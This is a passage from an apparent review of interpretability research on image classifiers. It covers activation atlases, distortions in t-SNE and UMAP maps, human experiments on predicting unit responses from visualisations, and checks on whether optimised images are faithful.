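Suppose v is (1, 0), one image produces (8, 0) and another produces (10, 10). The second image has the higher dot product, 10 against 8, although half of its activation is in a channel where v is zero. With n = 2, the second image scores only 10 × 0.5 = 5, while the first still scores 8. The team also found that "whitening" the activations, which evens out how much they vary in different directions, could improve the pictures, though they did not fully understand why.

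The team also labelled each cell with the class that its activations most support, which they found by averaging the activation × gradient attribution described in the previous section over the cell. In early layers the labels are fairly arbitrary, because a simple texture has no consistent effect on the output.

### What the maps of InceptionV1 contain

In the atlas for mixed4c, a layer about halfway through the network, animal heads fill the top left. Fur and backs appear below them, followed by legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then bare ground that gradually turns into beaches and water. The water pictures support classes such as "starfish", although they show no animals. Text, people and fruit have their own regions.

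Atlases of different layers suggest how the network combines simple patterns. Sand and water appear separately in mixed4c, and both support the class "sandbar". In mixed5b, the last layer before the class scores, a single picture contains both. In mixed4d, windows, cranes and water support "fireboat". The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly, so the water helps distinguish the two classes.

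Carter and colleagues also describe a vague mammal region in mixed4a that develops into distinct "peninsulas" in later layers. This claim concerns the shape of the map, so it depends much more on the layout algorithm than the observation about sand and water does. The same is true of the paths they trace across the map, such as one along which the number of people in the frame seems to grow. They caution that they drew these paths afterwards and do not know what happens along them in the original activation space. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, which presents a tool for biologists, lists non-existent trajectories among the known artefacts of such layouts.

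### The baseball and the shark

The team also made atlases for single classes, using only the activations that support the class. The atlas for "great white shark" contains water and triangular fins, as expected, but also something that looks like a baseball, as Carter (2019) explains in a Google blog post. The activations behind that picture support several kinds of ball, most strongly "baseball".

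To compare sharks with grey whales, the team plotted the activations by how much more they supported one class than the other. They concluded that one detector seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. If so, a baseball should count as evidence for a shark. They pasted a small baseball onto an ImageNet photograph of a grey whale, and the top label became "great white shark". When they enlarged the ball, the label became "baseball".

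Two other comparisons led to similar experiments:

| Original class | Target class | What the map suggested adding | Explanation proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey whale | Great white shark | A baseball | Stitching resembles teeth and a pink mouth |
| Snorkel | Scuba diver | A steam locomotive | Round, shiny metal resembles an air tank |
| Frying pan | Wok | Noodles | Training photographs show noodles more often in woks |

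The noodles lowered the original class's score less than the other patches did. Carter and colleagues say this makes sense because the noodle pictures lay nearer the middle of the comparison chart, where the two classes have similar support. The chart's horizontal axis shows the difference in attribution between the classes, and a layout algorithm sets only the vertical positions. This chart, which was used to choose the patches, was therefore less prone to layout errors than the full atlas.

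They then tested ten patches, each on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches changed the label to the target class in about two in five photographs. The rate rose to about one in two when the team could choose the best of the four corners and the best size. Some of that increase may come from having more attempts per photograph. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check whether covering part of the original object was enough to change the label.

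These tests are stronger evidence than the map. The apparent stitching in the picture could have come from the regulariser, the averaging of unrelated vectors, or a viewer's readiness to see a baseball. The class label beside it is also an approximation. The experiment avoids these problems because the researchers gave the network an ordinary picture of a baseball and recorded its classification, which could easily have remained "grey whale".

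The atlas gave the team the idea of trying a baseball, but the result does not fully establish their explanation. Unlike a noise patch, a baseball is also round and white. Pasting in a plain white ball, and then red stitching on a flat piece of leather, would show which property matters. The team tested only InceptionV1, and not every pair of classes suggested a patch. They add that adversarial patches, which an algorithm designs to fool a network, work far more reliably.

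### Sampling and averaging

An atlas can show only activations that occur in its sample. If a pattern appears in one photograph in 10,000 and covers 2 of a layer's 200 positions, about 100 of the million photographs contain it. Because the sample takes one random position from each photograph, it will include the pattern only about once. Carter and colleagues often found 100,000 activations sufficient. That is plausible for common patterns, but a sample of that size would usually miss this one. The sample can also reflect biases in the data. The people in the atlas have uniform skin colour, and the team suspects the training photographs are the reason.

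Averaging the vectors in a cell can produce a combination that no photograph contains. Suppose half of the vectors are (4, 0), from fur, and half are (0, 4), from grass. Their average is (2, 2), and an image optimised for it might show furry grass, even though no patch in the sample activated both channels. The attributions behind the class labels can also cancel out in the average, as they can in a heat map.

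Grid cell size affects how often this happens, and the researchers acknowledge that a poor choice can hide important features. They also tried k-means, which groups vectors by distance in the original space and so keeps each average close to real activations. They preferred the grid because it allows zooming and because the k-means pictures looked worse and were harder to interpret. Those are good reasons for a display, but a picture that is easier to interpret may be less faithful.

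Later tools offer ways to check the averages. *TopoAct* (2019) shows the picture of a group's average beside pictures of up to 15 individual activations from the group, so a viewer can see whether the average resembles any of them. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) adapts the atlas to show what excites or inhibits one unit. It runs the finished pictures back through the network and colours each border by the activation the picture produces.

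### What a flat map distorts

t-SNE, an older relative of UMAP that the team used for class atlases, shows how a layout can mislead. For each point i, it gives every other point j a share of affinity:

Pⱼ|ᵢ = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between points i and j in the original space, and σᵢ adjusts to how crowded the area around i is. t-SNE calculates similar affinities from distances on the map, then moves the points to minimise the KL divergence between the two sets of affinities.

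Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that very different data can give the same map. Suppose that 2σᵢ² is 1 and that a point has two neighbours, at distances 1 and 2. Their shares are 0.95 and 0.05. If we add 100 to both squared distances, the distances become 10.05 and 10.20. Every exponential in the formula shrinks by the same factor, which cancels, so the shares don't change. If we do this to every pair of points, the map stays the same, although the points are now almost equally far apart. So for any clustered dataset there is another with arbitrarily weak clusters and exactly the same t-SNE maps. In the paper's experiments, UMAP also drew similar clusters for a real dataset and its weakly clustered counterpart.

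t-SNE is also poor at showing outliers. In a sample of 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of whom had committed fraud, it mixed the fraudulent users in with the rest. An atlas could make such an error worse, because a rare activation that lands in an ordinary cell disappears into the average.

Some distortion is unavoidable in two dimensions. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, prove that for most possible patterns of neighbours, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and other points apart grows with the number of points. For example, if "neighbour" means closer than some distance r, a flat map can fit at most five neighbours around a point without making any of them neighbours of each other. A sixth would be within r of one of the others and look like its neighbour, even if the two are not neighbours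 in the original data.

Li and Scheidegger (2021), in *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour*, tested UMAP on GoogLeNet, the same architecture as InceptionV1. For one inner layer, UMAP's measure of error fell sharply as the number of dimensions rose from two to four, and kept falling until eight. A flat map of that layer therefore loses neighbour relationships that a few more dimensions would preserve. They used activations for whole images, so the effect may differ for an atlas, which uses activations from single positions.

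The gaps between clusters and their sizes are also unreliable. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) describes both algorithms as making neighbours attract each other and all points repel each other. UMAP's attraction is stronger, so it draws tighter clusters with clearer gaps from the same data. In maps of human genetic data, a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two. A group with more points also tends to take up more space, whether or not its members are more varied.

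The result can even change between runs. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) shows two UMAP layouts made with the same settings. One class seems to be split in two by another in the first layout but not in the second. *Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus* (2026) applied UMAP to measurements of 650 Inka knotted-cord records and found four clusters. When the study generated random data with the same averages and correlations but no real clusters, 65 per cent of the simulations still produced at least four. An atlas maker could run the same test before interpreting an apparent grouping on the map.

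### Layouts as a source of hypotheses

Researchers disagree about whether these distortions make the maps useless. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original gene data with its 30 nearest on the map. The average dissimilarity was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, the two lists share about 14 cells. They call such maps "counter-productive" for exploring biological data.

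Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply to another part of that paper, which compared maps only by how well they preserved distances. They argue that a map can distort distances and still keep similar cells together. In their tests, the maps preserved fewer than 40 per cent of each cell's ten nearest neighbours. Yet the neighbours on the map predicted a cell's type with more than 90 per cent accuracy, compared with less than 62 per cent for a standard linear projection. This is a good defence of regions such as "fur" or "water" in an atlas, which need only contain similar things, but not of the gaps between them. Cell types also looked much better separated on the maps than in the original data. Lause and colleagues take this as a sign that high-dimensional distances are uninformative, but the proof by Bergam and colleagues suggests that the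 maps may also exaggerate the separation.

The review by de Bodt and colleagues, who include UMAP's creator, Leland McInnes, compares such layouts to microscopes. The layouts can reveal things that nobody thought to look for, such as clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts, but researchers should always test the resulting hypotheses independently. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers on visual data analysis for *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*. They report that researchers commonly use the two methods for unsuitable tasks, such as judging the distance between clusters.

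The baseball experiment follows the review's advice to test what a map suggests. The review also advises against further computation on a two-dimensional layout, because later steps will pick up the layout's distortions. The atlas departs from this advice by averaging the vectors in each grid cell. One remedy would be to keep the flat map for display but average each vector with its nearest neighbours in the original activation space, so that an error in the layout could misplace a picture without changing what it shows.

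## Experiments on whether people can predict a unit from its pictures

The baseball experiment confirmed one idea researchers had taken from an atlas, but it did not measure how often viewers draw correct conclusions from such pictures. Since 2020, several teams have measured this in experiments with people, who usually study pictures of a unit and then predict how it will respond to photographs they have not seen.

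### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first study to test people's predictions about units inside a network instead of its final output. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 on one side of the screen, and nine that activated it very little on the other. Between them were two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, and participants chose the one they expected to activate the channel strongly. The reference images were either optimised images, made with the 2017 recipe, or real photographs from ImageNet. In a control condition, participants saw only the two new photographs.

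Ten people who knew about convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels. They chose correctly in 82 per cent of trials with optimised images and 92 per cent with photographs. With photographs they also answered about 3.7 seconds faster and were more often very confident. Without reference images, they did little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

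Lucky guesses inflate these scores. Suppose a participant knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest. Accuracy is then

a = k + (1 − k) / 2, so k = 2a − 1

By this estimate, participants knew the answer in 64 per cent of trials with optimised images and 84 per cent with photographs.

A second experiment, with 10 experts and 13 lay people, varied the number of reference images. With a single strongly activating image and nothing to contrast it with, accuracy was about 65 per cent for optimised images and 73 per cent for photographs. With all 18 images, accuracy was again high for photographs, at 91 per cent, but only 72 per cent for optimised images. The first experiment's figure of 82 per cent for optimised images may therefore be too high.

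Experts did not do significantly better than lay people. To check whether published examples give too good an impression, Borowski and colleagues included nine channels that researchers had picked because their pictures were easy to interpret. Neither optimised images nor photographs worked significantly better for these channels than for random ones. When the team combined the two kinds of image, they found a small advantage for the hand-picked channels. With only ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

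Photographs were not better for every unit. For one channel, four of the ten participants answered correctly with optimised images and nine with photographs. For another, these numbers were reversed. The team thought such channels were hard when the reference images varied a lot or showed nothing people have a name for.

The test may favour photographs, because participants had to classify photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are meant to show how units behave on natural inputs. This is a good defence of the test as a measure of usefulness, but participants may have done well just by matching photographs that looked alike.

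### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

*Feature Visualization* had made the stronger claim that optimised images separate what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it. In 2021 Zimmermann and several of the same researchers tested this by asking people to predict the effect of an intervention.

The team took photographs that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and made two copies of each. They covered part of each copy with a plain square, 90 pixels wide, placed where it left the activation lowest in one copy and highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. Someone who knows that a channel responds to dogs' eyes, for example, should choose the copy with the eyes still visible.

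The main comparison had five groups of 50 crowd workers. Each group saw a different kind of reference:

- nine optimised images
- nine top examples
- five top examples and four optimised images
- top examples with everything blurred except one important patch
- no reference images

Optimised images raised accuracy only from 60 per cent to about 67 or 68 per cent, and the other three kinds of picture raised it to 66 to 67 per cent. People could beat chance without any pictures because covering the main object usually matters more than covering the sky. The team found that always choosing the copy with the main object visible would score 63 per cent, as would always choosing the copy whose square hid the plainer patch. The pictures therefore added only about four points to the score of a simple rule that uses no information about the unit.

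If, as claimed in 2017, optimised images isolated causes and photographs did not, people given optimised images should have done better than people given photographs. They did not, which counts against the claim in that form. But the task may also be too insensitive to distinguish good pictures from bad ones. The blurred photographs directly showed people the important region and still gave no advantage. Two of the study's authors, who had designed the task, were only one to six points more accurate than the crowd workers. The square has a fixed size and shape, so it may cover only part of what matters, or much else as well.

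Scores also depend on the units and photographs, so scores from different versions of the task are not comparable. People tended to score higher when the two squares had very different effects on the activation. In the later VITAL study, people who saw images from the same 2017 method scored 87 per cent on a similar task with nine units of ResNet50.

The team also measured how often pairs of participants gave the same answers, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. No average kappa was above 0.40. People who saw optimised images agreed relatively little with one another, which suggests that they interpreted the same pictures differently.

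### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the two-photograph task to test whether larger and more accurate networks have units that are easier to understand. They compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of these passed the team's quality checks.

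Network size and the amount of training data made little difference. With photographs, accuracy was about 80 per cent for all nine networks, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Photographs helped people more than optimised images did for every network. Adversarial training produces clearer optimised images, and those from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 helped people significantly more than those from the ordinary version, but still less than photographs.

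The 2017 settings did not work well on the other networks, so the team adjusted them for each unit. They looked for the largest diversity term that still produced images at least as activating as the strongest photographs. This treats the networks more evenly, but a weaker diversity term would have added fewer unrelated details, so the optimised images might have scored higher with one.

In a further experiment, on ResNet-50 and a version of it trained in the same way as CLIP, the team made the questions harder by using less extreme photographs. The two photographs in each earlier question had come from the extreme ends of the unit's range. The new ones included photographs at the 99th percentile of activation. These are still close to the top, but in a training set of 1.2 million photographs, about 12,000 activate the unit more. Accuracy fell sharply with top examples as references, and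 almost to chance with optimised images. The team then tried even less extreme photographs with top examples only, and accuracy fell further.

This test would be unfair if the unit responded to one thing at the top of its range and to another just below it. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the distribution of activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, and concluded that the harder photographs should involve the same behaviour. That is plausible, but a smooth distribution doesn't prove it, because a polysemantic unit could respond very strongly to cats and a little less strongly to cars, with the two ranges overlapping and leaving no gap. Either way, people who had studied the pictures could not predict the unit's response to photographs that still activated it strongly.

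### Neurons and learned directions

Single neurons may be hard to predict, however good the pictures are, because they are the wrong units to study. Colin and colleagues tested this in the experiments on neurons and learned directions described earlier, which used top examples and no optimised images. The top row of the table shows the percentages of correct choices from their first experiment, and the other rows repeat the percentages given earlier.

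| Network | Contrasting photographs | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Those that activate the unit least | 78.8 | 83.5 |
| ResNet50 | Weakly activating, from similar categories | 76.2 | 85.1 |
| VGG16 | Weakly activating, from similar categories | 77.1 | 81.5 |

People did significantly better with the learned directions each time, and in both networks these directions became easier to recognise in deeper layers. ResNet50 and VGG16 were about equally easy to interpret from their neurons, but ResNet50 was easier to interpret from its learned directions. ResNet50's directions were spread over more neurons, so a test of single neurons may underestimate how interpretable it is.

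The directions' advantage may come partly from how the team chose them. For each neuron, the team learned ten directions from the 300 photographs that activated it most, and kept the one that was most often the strongest. This selects a theme that many of those photographs share. A typical direction from a dictionary for the whole layer might be less coherent, and the team left that question for later work.

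### Answering by elimination

The team changed the contrasting photographs after the first experiment because they had noticed that participants could answer by elimination. Suppose the strongly activating photographs show various fish, the contrasting ones show monkeys, and a participant must choose between a fish and a monkey. The participant can reject the monkey without knowing whether the unit responds to scales, fins or water. A few participants in the 2020 study had already said that when they could easily tell which photograph belonged with the weakly activating images, they chose the other one.

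Colin and colleagues therefore looked for weakly activating photographs from the same ImageNet categories as the strongly activating ones. Where they could not find enough, they used broader categories. When they inspected the trials, this appeared to have solved only part of the problem.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much the shortcut matters. They took the two-photograph task from the nine-network study and replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of each unit's range, ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000. These middle-ranked photographs contain little or no information about what activates the unit, so people should have scored 50 per cent if the task measured only their understanding of the unit. Instead, 62 participants scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 46 participants scored 53.6 per cent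 for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, both significantly above chance.

An automated version of the task helps to explain how this is possible. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that compares how similar images look. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a photograph q and a set of reference images E. Let q₊ be the correct answer, q₋ the wrong one, and E₊ and E₋ the strongly and weakly activating references. The program favours the correct answer when

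[s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋)] − [s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋)] > 0

The same terms in a different order give

[s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₋, E₊)] + [s(q₋, E₋) − s(q₊, E₋)] > 0

Only the first bracket uses the strongly activating references. If they are uninformative, both photographs might have a similarity of 0.3 to them, which makes the bracket zero. But if the wrong photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to the weakly activating references and the correct one only 0.2, the sum is 0.4 and the program still gets the right answer.

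The program's scores closely matched human accuracy, with a correlation of 0.80 for individual units and 0.98 for the averages of whole networks. Noise in the human data would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82 for individual units. Zimmermann and colleagues then used the program to find the easiest and hardest of the untested units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. In a new experiment, 236 people were significantly more accurate on the easy units than on random ones, and significantly less accurate on the hard units.

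The program saves on expensive experiments, and the team used it to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. But the task doesn't require a hypothesis about what the unit detects, since the program succeeds by comparing how images look. People may do more than this, but we can't tell from their scores. The elimination problem may also affect the large survey of networks, because the program imitates the same task.

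Colin and colleagues argue that the shortcut makes earlier comparisons between networks unreliable. The nine-network study reported scores of 83 per cent for ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for ViT-B/32. Subtracting the scores people got with uninformative photographs leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses their ranking.

The reversal depends on the correction used. Suppose again that people know the answer in a share k of the trials, but that in the rest they score b by elimination instead of 50 per cent. Then k = (a − b) / (1 − b), which gives 57.5 per cent for ResNet-50 and 56.9 per cent for ViT-B/32, practically a tie. Under either correction, the original three-point lead is not evidence that ResNet-50 is easier to understand.

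### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out a wrong answer. In one, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to respond. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on the final layer of six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and ViT-B, were trained on labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which are trained on broad data for use in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with text. To compare features with similar roles, the team chose 559 photographs from different categories and took the three features that contributed most to each network's classification of each photograph.

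For every feature, participants saw an optimised image made with MACO, nine top examples, and a heat map for each example. The heat maps came from RISE, a method that hides random parts of a photograph many times and records how the feature's activation changes. The team also used RISE to make a heat map of the new photograph, which they hid from participants and used to score the participants' clicks.

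Heat maps differ in how concentrated they are, so the team adjusted the scores. Let p be the share of pixels that are cooler than the one the participant clicked, and m the share that are cooler than the map's average heat. The score is

0.5 · p / m if p is below m, and 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m) otherwise

For a concentrated feature, m might be 0.7. A click on a pixel hotter than 85 per cent of the others then scores 0.75, and a click on one hotter than 35 per cent scores 0.25. A click at the average heat always scores 0.5, which the team treats as chance. But someone who clicked at random would average 0.75 − 0.5m, which is 0.40 when m is 0.7 and 0.30 when m is 0.9. The chance level therefore still varies between features, and is lower for concentrated ones.

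The team scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. They measured plausibility by using CLIP to compare each description with small crops around the point of highest activation in each of the nine top examples. Unrelated descriptions and crops had an average similarity of 0.19, and the highest scores were about 0.35. They measured agreement by using a language model to rate how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

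About 13,400 responses from 377 people remained after quality checks. The table gives the median scores, with the pointing score as a percentage.

| Network | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
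| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored lower on pointing, plausibility and agreement than ViT-B, which is about the same size. The smaller ViT-S scored only slightly higher than DINOv3 and CLIP on pointing. CLIP's plausibility score needs some caution because CLIP was also the judge, but six other judge models gave similar results.

The choice of autoencoder had little effect on the pointing scores. When the team trained a second autoencoder for each network from a different random start, between 50 and 84 per cent of the original features had a close match in the new set. Counting only the matched features changed the networks' pointing scores by at most 3.3 points.

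The best predictor of a network's scores was how concentrated its features were, with a correlation of 0.91 for pointing and 0.99 for plausibility. This makes sense, because a feature that responds to one small area gives people something definite to point at and name. But some of the correlation could come from the RISE heat maps, because the team used them to calculate concentration, to score pointing and to make the crops for judging plausibility.

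Colin and colleagues also conclude that more capable networks do not have features that are harder for people to interpret, since none of the correlations with performance was statistically significant. But six networks are too few to establish this, and the data are compatible with a substantial trade-off between capability and interpretability. The correlation between plausibility and performance at dividing images into labelled regions was large (−0.77, p = 0.072).

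### Confidence and accuracy

People can feel that they understand a network's features when they don't. Participants were more confident about DINOv2's features than about those of any other network, yet DINOv2 came last on pointing and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Across all six networks, confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). Some participants were confident in descriptions that fitted the top examples poorly, while others gave good descriptions with little confidence.

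Agreement between people is also an unreliable check. If the top examples all show dogs on grass, several people might describe a feature as "dog" when it responds to the grass. CLIP might also score that description highly if the crops included part of a dog. The pointing task could expose the mistake if the dog and the grass were in separate parts of the new photograph.

In the 2020 study, by contrast, participants used optimised images to predict activations well above chance, although on average they did not find the images especially intuitive. Before the main task, Borowski and colleagues asked them to rate how intuitive the images were as explanations of a unit's top photographs, on a scale from −100 to 100. The ratings varied widely and averaged close to neutral. In the second experiment, participants gave ratings again at the end, and the average had risen significantly for only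 one of three units. Some participants also said that their first impression of an optimised image was more reliable than careful study. People's ratings of the images and their confidence are not good substitutes for testing whether they can predict activations.

### Using a heat map as the answer key

In the earlier experiments, the researchers calculated the correct answer by running the photographs through the network. The pointing task instead relies on a heat map, which can misrepresent what the network responds to. RISE has the advantage of measuring the effect of changes to the image, but the result still depends on how it hides parts of the image. Participants also learned about each feature from RISE maps before being scored against RISE maps. If RISE regularly exaggerated the importance of the main object, participants could learn to click on that object and score well.

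Colin and colleagues checked this by scoring the same clicks with HSIC, another method that works by changing the image. The hottest points on the HSIC maps usually lay in hot areas of the RISE maps, so the two methods largely agreed. All six networks scored lower with HSIC. ViT-B remained first with 73.8, but ViT-S fell to 69.2, below DINOv3 at 72.4 and CLIP at 72.2. DINOv2 and SigLIP remained the lowest two, in reverse order, and the team says the broad ranking stayed the same. But the finding that both label-trained networks beat all the foundation models at pointing depends on using RISE.

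Another option is to compare people's predictions with the feature's actual activations. Chiaburu and colleagues did this in a small survey about two sparse autoencoder features, one for branches and one for water. Most participants named the features correctly. They then predicted how strongly each feature would respond in different parts of new images. The average correlation between their predictions and the real activations was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, with large differences between people. The feature was not active anywhere in six of the 20 images, and only 7 of 16 participants recognised all or nearly all of these cases. Two features are too few for a general conclusion, but the survey shows that a person can give a feature a sensible name and still not know when it will be active.

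Even activations are an imperfect standard for scoring clicks when the model is a vision transformer. Each patch can receive information from the rest of the image in earlier layers, so a feature may be active at one position because of something elsewhere. Activations show where the feature is active, while a method such as RISE estimates which parts of the image make it active, so a click could be right by one standard and wrong by the other.

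### Helpful pictures and faithful pictures

These experiments suggest that top examples are the better starting point for predicting how a unit responds to photographs. They helped people more than optimised images did in the two-photograph task and about as much in the covering task, where a mixture of both gave no extra benefit. The 2026 study cannot show whether optimised images add anything, because every participant saw all three kinds of picture together. Most of the direct comparisons used the 2017 recipe or a close variant. The later studies of MACO and VITAL found advantages over that recipe, but did not establish that their images are more useful than top examples.

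The experiments provide less evidence about whether an optimised image is faithful. When a participant gives a wrong answer, the picture may have misrepresented the unit, or it may have shown something accurate that the person could not use. Borowski and colleagues found an example of the second problem. Their optimised images activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the channels' top photographs did, so the researchers tried stopping the optimisation as soon as the activations were equal. The resulting images had little contrast and hardly any recognisable content, so people would probably learn almost nothing from them.

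## A check and a proof on how far an optimised image can be trusted

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested optimised images without relying on human viewers. They fed the images back into the network and compared the activations in each layer with those that photographs produce. They also proved that one can predict little about a unit from its lowest and highest points alone.

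### Comparing activations layer by layer

Sanity checks for heat maps had existed since 2018, but Geirhos and colleagues knew of none for optimised images and devised their own. Photographs of cats share features such as paws and fur, so they should activate some of the same units inside the network. If an optimised image for the class "cat" shows how the network recognises cats in photographs, it should activate those units too. The team tested class units because training fixes what each should respond to, whereas nobody knows in advance what a hidden unit should detect.

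For each layer, they calculated three average similarities between activations:

- s_same, between photographs of the same class
- s_diff, between photographs of different classes
- s_opt, between optimised images and photographs of the same class

They then placed the third on a scale set by the other two:

score = (s_opt − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

A score of 1 means the optimised images resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble one another. A score of 0 means the optimised images resemble photographs of their class no more than photographs of another class do.

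The measure of similarity was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations and ignores their size. This is sensible because optimised images often activate units far more strongly than photographs do. If there are no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a unit's ranks in two lists of n activations. The table shows this calculation for an invented layer with four units.

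| Input | Fur | Ear | Sky | Wheel | Correlation with cat photograph A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photograph A | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | – |
| Cat photograph B | 7 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Aeroplane photograph | 1 | 0 | 9 | 5 | −0.6 |
| Optimised cat image | 30 | 3 | 5 | 20 | 0.2 |

The optimised image activates the fur unit most, as it should, but also strongly activates the wheel unit. Its score is (0.2 + 0.6) / (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.57.

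The check used InceptionV1 and the 2017 recipe, with ten randomly chosen classes and ten optimised images for each. The team took samples because comparing all the photographs of different classes in ImageNet's validation set, across all 138 layers and sublayers, would have taken about 1,800 years. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the optimised images resembled photographs of their own class about as little as photographs of unrelated classes did. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

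Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good picture may differ from photographs in its edges and simple textures. But the scores were also low in middle layers, where the researchers would expect a cat's features to matter. They conclude that the method does not explain how networks process natural images.

### What a low score can mean

A reviewer asked whether optimised images score low only because they are unusual inputs, so the team recalculated the two ends of the scale with other photographs. One set, ImageNet-V2, has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard classifiers are roughly 10 to 15 per cent less accurate on it. The other, NINCO, contains only things outside ImageNet's classes. In both sets, photographs of the same class still resembled one another more than the optimised images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers.

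This rules out a mild change of subject or style as the explanation. A larger change could still explain the result, since both sets consist of photographs and the team compared them only with each other. Comparing drawings of cats with photographs of cats would test more directly whether unusual images of the right subject also score low.

The score may also be lower because the check compares activations position by position. The largest layer in the comparison has 802,816 values, one for each of 64 channels at 112 by 112 positions, so the correlation depends on where each channel is active. Photographers tend to put a cat near the middle of the frame, whereas an optimised image may scatter cat faces across it. Such an image could activate the same channels as a photograph but in different places. Averaging each channel over the whole image before comparing would separate differences in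 which channels are active from differences in where they are active.

A score somewhat below 1 is desirable. *Feature Visualization* claims that optimisation leaves out things that merely accompany the cause of a network's response. If so, an optimised image of a cat should lack the sofas and carpets found in many photographs of cats, which would lower its score. But missing sofas and carpets could hardly explain a score near 0 in layers with channels for parts of animals.

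The scale is least reliable in layers where the class of a photograph makes little difference. The team excluded the few layers in which s_same and s_diff differed by less than 0.01, but even when the difference is 0.02, a change of 0.005 in s_opt moves the score by 0.25. The published curve also averages over seven neighbouring layers, so its broad shape is more trustworthy than its value at any one layer.

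Görgün and colleagues found similar evidence in another network, ResNet50. They used t-SNE to plot its activations, in the layer before the output, for photographs and optimised images of five dog breeds. The photographs formed five clusters, while the images from the 2017 method all fell on a single point away from them. A t-SNE map is weak evidence about distances, but the network's classifications also suggest that optimised images activate unrelated features. For a photograph of a Maltese dog, ResNet50 ranked the Lhasa, another small long-haired dog, second. For MACO's image of the same class, it ranked "silky terrier" first and "coral reef" second, giving "coral reef" a probability of 0.20.

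A picture could score highly on the check and still mislead viewers. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic optimised image of a cow on grass would pass the check, but a viewer would probably conclude that the unit detects cows. A picture that passes can also be hard to read. DeepInversion's images fell in the correct clusters in the t-SNE map, but Görgün and colleagues found it hard to recognise a dog in them.

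### A method that passes the check

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a method that its developers put through a version of the same check. It starts from a photograph, x₀, instead of noise, and exaggerates whatever in the photograph activates the chosen unit. It maximises

f(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where f is the unit's activation, h lists the activations of another layer, usually an early one, and λ sets how heavily departures from the photograph count. At each step, the method applies the same random crops and noise to both images.

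The choice of layer for h visibly affects the image. Penalising changes to the pixels themselves produced faint patterns all over the image, much like an adversarial example. A penalty in a late layer allowed distortions and new objects. A penalty in an early layer confined most of the changes to details that were already there, which produced natural-looking images without a generator or an adversarially trained network.

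The paper measured similarity by Pearson correlation, averaged over all layers. Conventional optimised images again did badly. With a suitable λ, the new images resembled photographs of their class more closely than those photographs resembled one another. The similarity was much lower when λ was zero. When λ was very large, the images matched natural photographs well in early layers but less well in later ones.

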